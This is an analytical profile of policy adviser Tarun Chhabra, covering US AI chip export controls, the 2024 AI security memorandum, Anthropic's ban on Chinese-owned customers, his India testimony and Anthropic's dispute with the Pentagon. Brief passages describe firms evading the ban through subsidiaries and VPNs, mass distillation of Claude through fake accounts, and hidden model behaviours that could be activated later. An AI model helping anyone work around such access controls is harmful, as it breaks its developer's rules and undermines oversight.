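In June 2024 Chhabra spoke at a Council on Foreign Relations debate on China policy, transcribed in *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024). The moderator, Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post, asked about Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that had worked closely with Huawei. Chhabra called Microsoft's arrival generally positive but said it would take time to replace the old equipment and build confidence that American technology would not leak to China. He added that leakage was not the only concern, since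 a government with a large surveillance apparatus could use advanced AI to make predictions about individuals. He had raised the same worry in his 2019 brief and was now applying it to buyers of American technology.

The AI diffusion rule, issued a week before Biden left office, set a general policy for such cases. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them. Most other countries could each buy up to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and companies that met security standards. The rule also restricted exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of the most powerful closed AI models.

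India was in the middle group, and many Indians took offence. Chhabra defended the system at the Carnegie Global Tech Summit in April 2025, as reported in The Tribune's *Tarun Chabra, former US coordinator for Technology backs India-US alignment*. He said China had been getting computing power that Washington did not want it to have, and that officials had lacked a tool to deal with chips going to Southeast Asia. They had also feared that AI data centres would move offshore quickly, though not to India, and had not expected the ceilings to limit India's actual plans. His account of the numbers is reasonable, but he said less about how the ranking looked, which a government courting a partner also has to consider.

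### The AI memorandum

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mostly left out military and intelligence uses and called for a separate memorandum on them. At the June 2024 event, Chhabra appeared with Maher Bitar, the NSC's coordinator for intelligence and defence policy, and Nakashima introduced both men as central to drafting the memorandum. Bitar said the work involved "the largest small group you can imagine", with agencies from across the government.

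Sullivan launched the memorandum at the National Defense University on 24 October 2024. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he thanked staff from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the NSC for producing it. The memorandum, which researchers annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), covers three main subjects.

Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for AI companies on model testing. It was to arrange voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models, the most capable of their time. The testers would check whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department would run classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

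Biden told the national security agencies to use AI more and to change how they hired people and bought technology to make that possible. Chhabra had explained the reason in June, saying that a company soon notices when it falls behind its competitors, but a military might find out only through "strategic surprise" on the battlefield.

A companion framework barred federal agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from taking humans out of the decisions leading to a president's order to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks and keep human oversight. The framework did not regulate AI companies.

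Ben Buchanan's role overlapped with Chhabra's. Buchanan had been a director for technology and national security on the NSC staff before becoming the White House special adviser for AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He discussed both domestic and international AI policy there that December, so he spoke for AI policy as a whole, while Chhabra handled technology competition and, with Bitar, the national security process. Their contributions to the memorandum are harder to separate, and Chhabra should not get sole credit for it.

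Chhabra was promoted during this work. He was still senior director at the June event, but by a Harvard seminar on 23 September 2024, the Belfer Center's *A Conversation with Tarun Chhabra* lists him as deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. Jason Matheny had held the coordinator's title earlier, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech National Security and China* (2024).

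His personal role was clearer in talks with Beijing. On 14 May 2024 he and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to Geneva for discussions on AI risk (Watson, 2024, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*). Chhabra told the June audience that the two sides did not yet agree on what the main risks were, and that US technology controls "are not up for negotiation". He also said China had not agreed to keep autonomous systems out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. That November Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva meeting may have helped, but one round of talks is weak evidence that it did.

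### Working with allies

Chhabra drew three lessons from this period in his 2025 ChinaTalk interview. The first was that an allied leader's office responded best when it dealt with the White House. In his experience, only that office could bring the trade ministry, which worries about market share and Chinese retaliation, to a joint decision with the defence and intelligence services, which worry about China's military.

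He also said that moving first "really matters sometimes", because a presidential decision shows allies that Washington is serious. In 2019 he had warned that controls on chipmaking tools could backfire if the United States acted alone. The Dutch and Japanese agreement supports his later view, but the case was unusual because three countries made nearly all the important machines. CSIS (2023) pointed out that the policy would probably have backfired if other countries had filled the gap.

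His last lesson was that partners need an office like his own. He saw Japan and South Korea build up staffs for "economic security", and India and Australia develop something similar. Some governments asked the Biden White House how to do it.

The best example is the US–India initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, or iCET. Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it in May 2022, and their national security advisers, Sullivan and Ajit Doval, launched it in Washington on 31 January 2023. The two national security councils ran it directly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). It covered areas including chips, quantum computing, telecoms, space and defence production.

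Chhabra described the chip work on 22 February 2024 at an event in Washington, held by the think tank ITIF, on a study of India's chip industry. The study had grown out of the initiative. Chakraborty's *Can India assume greater role in semiconductor value chains?* paraphrases him as saying that both countries needed better supply chains, that India could become a key partner in training workers, and that export controls should do more to help deals go through. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *A Road Less Traveled* (2024) lists another appearance that year, a talk to New York University law students on the day Sullivan launched the AI memorandum.

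### Late, leaky and costly?

Chhabra largely concedes that the controls came late. Asked about their pace, he told ChinaTalk that anyone in his job would have wanted to do more, faster. The delays weakened the controls by letting China buy the A800 for a year, Dutch tools for most of a year, and high-bandwidth memory until December 2024.

Smugglers also evaded the controls. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'* (Combs 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, played down the importance of smuggling. The CNAS range is wide because so little is known, but even 140,000 chips would be enough for several very large training clusters.

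Export controls have cost American firms money, but not all of the losses came from Biden's rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a "failure" in May 2025 and valued the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*. His company would benefit from looser controls. Nvidia had just written off $5.5 billion of H20 chips because of a restriction Trump imposed in April 2025. Under Biden, it could legally sell the H20 to China.

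The most serious objection is that the controls sped up the development of China's own chip industry. Chhabra answered at the Council on Foreign Relations that Beijing had decided before 2022 to replace American suppliers, so Washington could choose only whether China would have full access to American technology in the meantime. He pointed to solar panels, telecoms equipment, critical minerals and drug ingredients, where the United States had left these industries to the market and China had come to dominate anyway.

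Those cases show that open trade does not prevent substitution, but controls may still speed it up, because a Chinese cloud company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a much stronger reason to put up with Huawei's early faults. A partial test came in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a much better chip than the H20. Within days his AI adviser, David Sacks, said China was rejecting it in favour of domestic chips, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). That fits Chhabra's account of Beijing's intentions, but it happened after three years of controls had given Beijing good reason to distrust American supply, so it cannot show what China would have done without them.

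His other reply is that critics should compare today's China with a China that had never faced controls, rather than with the China of 2022. He argues that Chinese developers have talent, energy and money, and lack only the hardware. His comparison is the right one, and the evidence on hardware mostly supports him. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing on the H200 decision, one speaker said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make its equal for another two years. The speaker added that, according to Huawei's published plans, the company's next chip would be worse than its current one. The controls did not create the whole gap, because China was already behind in chipmaking before 2022, but without them Chinese developers could have kept buying the better chips.

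Huawei tries to make up the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them. White House officials reportedly judged it equal to an Nvidia system with 72 chips, though the House Select Committee on China (2025) questioned that assessment. Even if the officials were right, Huawei needs more than five chips to do the work of one of Nvidia's, so its progress depends on how many it can make. The decision to allow H200 sales reportedly took account of forecasts that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Production on that scale would narrow the gap.

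The controls seem to have kept China short of computing power while giving Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. Chhabra accepts this trade-off because he expects the next few years of AI to matter most, though someone who expects slower progress has much less reason to accept it.

### What remains

Chhabra told ChinaTalk that he was proudest of building bipartisan support for these policies. That support has proved weakest for the chip controls, the policy most closely associated with him. Trump's officials scrapped the diffusion rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. They stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April but allowed them again in July. That month, Trump's AI czar, David Sacks, argued in Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) that American competition would hurt Huawei. A former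 official told The Wire China that summer, in *Walling Off China* (2025), that "export controls aren't in vogue."

The H200 decision went much further. By the 2023 formula, that chip scores about 15,800, more than three times the licence threshold and almost seven times the H20's score. In January 2026 Commerce began reviewing licence applications for chips of that class case by case, instead of usually refusing them. Exporters still needed a licence, and the White House was still withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to IANS's *White House defends limited chip shipments to China*. Export Compliance Daily's *US Still Planning to Deny China 'Highest-End' Chip Tech* (2025) reported that Kratsios had said strict controls on chipmaking tools would stay. Officials have changed the chip terms so often that these statements may not match the exact policy in December 2026.

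Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI memorandum on his first day in office. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and kept testing models with companies' consent.

The less famous measures have lasted better. The vehicle rule took effect in March 2025 and the data rule in April, both under Trump. Congress wrote outbound investment controls into law in December 2025, so a future president could not end them just by withdrawing Biden's order.

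## 2025 and 2026: National security policy at Anthropic

Chhabra left the White House in January 2025 and joined Anthropic some months later, though the exact date is unclear. Elizabeth Kelly, another former Biden official, arrived in March and was already there when The Daily Beast called Chhabra a recent hire. By early September he was giving interviews as head of national security policy.

Anthropic's job advertisements describe Chhabra's role better than his biographies do. One was for a deputy to run the team day to day while the head concentrates on outside engagements, strategic positioning and final decisions. Another, *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber*, is for a specialist who would report to him and present the company's views on cybersecurity to the US government, allied democracies and operators of critical infrastructure. His job is therefore largely to represent Anthropic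 to governments. The adverts do not describe him as having authority over what the company builds or whom it sells to.

His Aspen Security Forum biography still listed his Anthropic job and Hoover fellowship in July 2026, and he presumably still held both that December.

### Three races

Chhabra set out his views most fully in the ChinaTalk interview, recorded on 4 September 2025. He divided the competition with China into three races. The first is to build the most capable models, which takes electricity, talent and chips. The second is to get other countries to build on American systems rather than Chinese ones. The third is over how quickly each country's companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies put AI to real use.

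Chips matter in all three, so Chhabra wants to keep American chips out of Chinese data centres even when those centres only compete with US companies for customers. This aim is broader than slowing China's progress at the frontier, and it is partly commercial.

He bases his case for urgency on two forecasts. He said Anthropic saw no significant slowdown in how fast models were mastering the standard tests, and still expected "transformative capabilities" within three years. He told listeners to discount that view because it came from an AI company. But if they thought it more likely than not, or 60 or 70 percent likely, he said, the United States should prepare for it and should not "try to make this a close race". He also forecast that hardware would remain the American advantage for the next several years. He expects China to replace American chips eventually, so he sees the export controls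 as a way to use that period well.

Both forecasts have to come true for the plan to work as intended. If there is a 65 percent chance of transformative AI within three years and an independent 80 percent chance that the hardware lead lasts that long, the chance of both is 52 percent. Chhabra could reasonably answer that roughly even odds are good enough when the stakes are this high. But he did not define "transformative", so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong by September 2028.

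As his main evidence, he said that Anthropic's engineers were using its coding model for about 90 percent of their tasks, and that much national security work, especially in cyber operations, also involves writing code. He also cited a 2025 company claim that AI had made it very cheap to repeat a major data breach.

Chhabra wanted tighter limits on supplying components for chipmaking tools and on servicing the tools, to protect the hardware lead. A Chinese factory that bought a restricted machine before the rules changed still needs spare parts and technicians. He doubted that Nvidia's software would keep Chinese developers using its chips. Anthropic had learned to train its models on Amazon's Trainium chips for purely commercial reasons, and he thought a determined state could probably make a similar switch.

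He did not think AI would make up for weakness elsewhere. One of his biggest worries was whether American factories and defence firms could make use of new discoveries. He also said it is hard to deter an enemy who expects you to run out of munitions in a couple of weeks.

The interview also covered a project with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons. The agency and Anthropic had worked together on classifiers, programs that pick out dangerous requests to an AI model, in this case requests for help with nuclear weapons. The work combined the agency's knowledge of which technical details are sensitive with the company's knowledge of how people use its models. Anthropic was discussing the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and Chhabra hoped other developers would adopt similar safeguards. He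 described the project as the company's work and claimed no personal part in it.

### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access by setting up a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibited this on the day of the interview.

The new rule covers any organization, wherever it operates, whose owners control it from a country that Anthropic does not serve. It applies automatically if companies headquartered in such countries own more than 50 percent of the organization, directly or indirectly. A Singapore firm with a Beijing parent is therefore excluded, even if the parent holds its shares through a company in another country. Because the test is based on corporate ownership, a Chinese founder's independent start-up in Singapore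 would not be excluded for the founder's nationality alone. The Commerce Department took a similar approach in October 2023, when it extended the chip controls to foreign branches of Chinese companies.

Chhabra gave three reasons for the change. Chinese security agencies might benefit from applications that these firms built on Claude. The firms could also use American models to compete with American companies around the world. And they might copy the models through distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. He said distillation is harder to detect when a customer already sends a very large volume of requests.

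Schneider suggested that getting companies to make less money was now Chhabra's "thing". Chhabra replied that this was "very much a leadership decision" and consistent with the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Chhabra may have advised on the decision, but the public record shows only that he explained and defended it.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). RTÉ reported that Anthropic was then worth $183 billion, so it could afford the loss, but few companies turn away that much lawful business.

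The real loss may have been smaller, because some customers kept using Claude. A 2026 Financial Times investigation, summarized in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, found that the Chinese financial technology group Ant had given employees Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions accessed through virtual private networks. Other firms gained access through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. None of this reportedly broke US or Chinese law, but it broke Anthropic's terms of service.

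Anthropic responded by checking for signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, and by targeting resellers that pass requests through overseas accounts. It also told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used thousands of fake accounts to distil Claude through tens of millions of exchanges. Like Commerce with its Entity List, Anthropic has difficulty identifying the real buyer. Its penalties are also weaker, because it can close an account but cannot fine or prosecute anyone.

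### India as a swing state

On 17 February 2026, Chhabra testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In his written statement, *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra* (Chhabra, 2026), he called India the "single most important swing state" in the technology contest with the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that India will choose the suppliers of its telecoms networks, data centres, AI services and connected cars over the next decade, and that those choices will help decide whether the wider region runs on democratic or Chinese technology. He also argued that American companies need India's 1.4 billion consumers to match the scale of their Chinese competitors.

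He began with evidence that Beijing already puts pressure on India. Chinese customs had held up German tunnel-boring machines on their way to Indian projects. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences for rare earth magnets, with delays of 45 days or more. By July 2025 hundreds of Chinese engineers had left Foxconn's iPhone factories in India. Chhabra attributed their withdrawal to a Chinese strategy of keeping know-how from competitors.

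He acknowledged India's weaknesses. It was building one commercial chip factory, for older types of chip, while China had more than 40. India imported over 90 percent of its essential chipmaking inputs and was unlikely to compete in developing frontier AI soon. Its strength was in applying AI. He suggested that whoever worked out how to bring AI diagnostics to 800 million rural Indians could set the standard for the developing world.

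When asked for his best recommendation, Chhabra chose a plan to align Indian and US restrictions on Chinese communications technology, according to the transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on India, China, and the Balance of Power in the Indo-Pacific* (2026). Banning an untrusted supplier works like an extremely high tariff. If both countries defined a trusted supplier the same way, companies that met the definition would gain a shared market of nearly 1.8 billion people. He thought other countries could easily copy the US rule on connected vehicles, and he proposed a similar framework for AI that would exclude vendors under the Chinese Communist Party's control.

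Other recommendations covered what the United States should ask of India in return. Before sharing more advanced chips, reactor designs or jet engines, Washington should expect India to enforce export controls that keep them from reaching China. He advised a gradual transition away from Russia, which supplied about a third of India's crude oil imports in 2025, with no major new purchases of Russian weapons. He again wanted leaders' offices to run the technology partnership, because he thought ministries left to themselves would delay. The history of civil nuclear cooperation supports his concern about delay, since American companies have yet to build a reactor in India under the agreement the two countries signed in 2008.

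Soumya Bhowmick of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, gave the commission a different account. China supplied 16 percent of India's imports, including electronic parts, machinery and drug ingredients that Indian factories could not quickly replace. He said that India was managing its dependence and did not see a simple choice between two camps, and that its buyers cared a great deal about price. Chhabra's examples of coercion give India a motive to find other suppliers, but they also show how much Beijing could hurt Indian factories in the meantime. Chhabra's shared market would exist only if India accepted those costs, which he did not estimate.

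Price also matters in AI, and one commissioner pointed out that 17 of the 20 leading open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, were Chinese. Anyone can download and run an open model. Chhabra replied that American firms had coped with India's price sensitivity before, and that the real question was whether buyers could trust the vendor. He warned of political bias and of hidden behaviours that could be activated later. He also objected to models built by distillation, which he called "essentially kind of industrial espionage". Bias and hidden behaviours are risks to an Indian hospital or bank, whereas distillation mainly harms the companies whose models are copied, including Anthropic.

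Chhabra signed his hearing statement as a Hoover fellow and did not mention Anthropic in it. The commissioner who introduced him mentioned only Hoover and the White House. The commission's witness biography listed his Anthropic job, so he was not hiding it. But he was asking Congress to help shut Chinese competitors out of a market where his employer could sell its own models, and he should have disclosed that interest in the statement itself.

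### The dispute with the Pentagon

Ten days after the hearing, Anthropic lost its place as a supplier to the US government. In the September interview, Chhabra had praised the Trump administration for its focus on AI adoption and mentioned that Anthropic had a Defense Department contract. But the company would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said its uses would be lawful and refused any further limits.

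Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him that no company could dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Amodei answered that the company's limits had never got in the military's way. According to Tech Policy Press, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to back down. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its technology in military work. The armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran during a six-month phase-out. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

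The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

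No public record documents Chhabra's part in this dispute. A head of national security policy would normally advise on it, but in the known accounts Amodei speaks for the company. Chhabra had said in the interview that military doctrine and planning need to come from the government, with companies advising when invited. But he was talking about how armed forces adopt new tools, so the remark does not show what he thought of the contract terms.

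In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone, Fortune reported. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. By then the government was treating frontier models as strategic goods, as Chhabra had long urged, but Anthropic lost customers as a result.

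### Influence and self-interest

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, counts Chhabra among 14 people who went to Anthropic from the White House and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and State. Two others it names also came from the NSC staff. It ranks Anthropic as the second most popular destination for officials leaving for the AI industry. Ben Buchanan also advises the company. The group is concerned that such hires help AI companies shape the policies that affect them.

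Trump's allies have made a more partisan version of the charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. On 1 March 2026, two days after Trump's order against Anthropic, Sacks attacked the company for hiring the officials behind Biden's AI policy, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group that shares his view. The group also reported that later that month he said Anthropic wanted developers to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips abroad, which would protect large firms from newcomers.

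Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the October attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei also rejected it, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). People who want stricter rules have the opposite complaint. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked bill drafted by the company not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. That fits poorly with Sacks's portrayal of Anthropic as seeking the heaviest regulation it can get, though a company can favour federal rules and still want them on its own terms.

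The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, while working in the White House, had brought in Buchanan from CSET, and that a major investor in Anthropic had funded CSET. Some people called this a conflict of interest. Chhabra had also worked at CSET, but he and his co-authors proposed controls on chipmaking tools in February 2020, a year before Anthropic existed, so he cannot have begun supporting them for the company's sake.

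Chhabra was arguing for a harder line on China in 2019 and for limits on its computing power in 2022, so Anthropic appears to have hired someone who already agreed with it, rather than paid for his opinions. His value in gaining access to government is also doubtful, because the administration he knew best had left office and his colleagues' Biden connections gave Sacks something to attack.

The point about commercial interest is harder to dismiss. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and they may leave more chips for American buyers such as Anthropic. A trusted-AI framework in India would remove competitors from a large market. Chhabra listed competition with American companies among his reasons for the ownership rule. But Anthropic also gave up some Chinese revenue and risked its government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and profit alone does not easily explain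 those decisions. The company can have both commercial and security motives. Because its security advice usually also serves its business interests, Congress needs evidence for that advice from people who do not work for an AI company.
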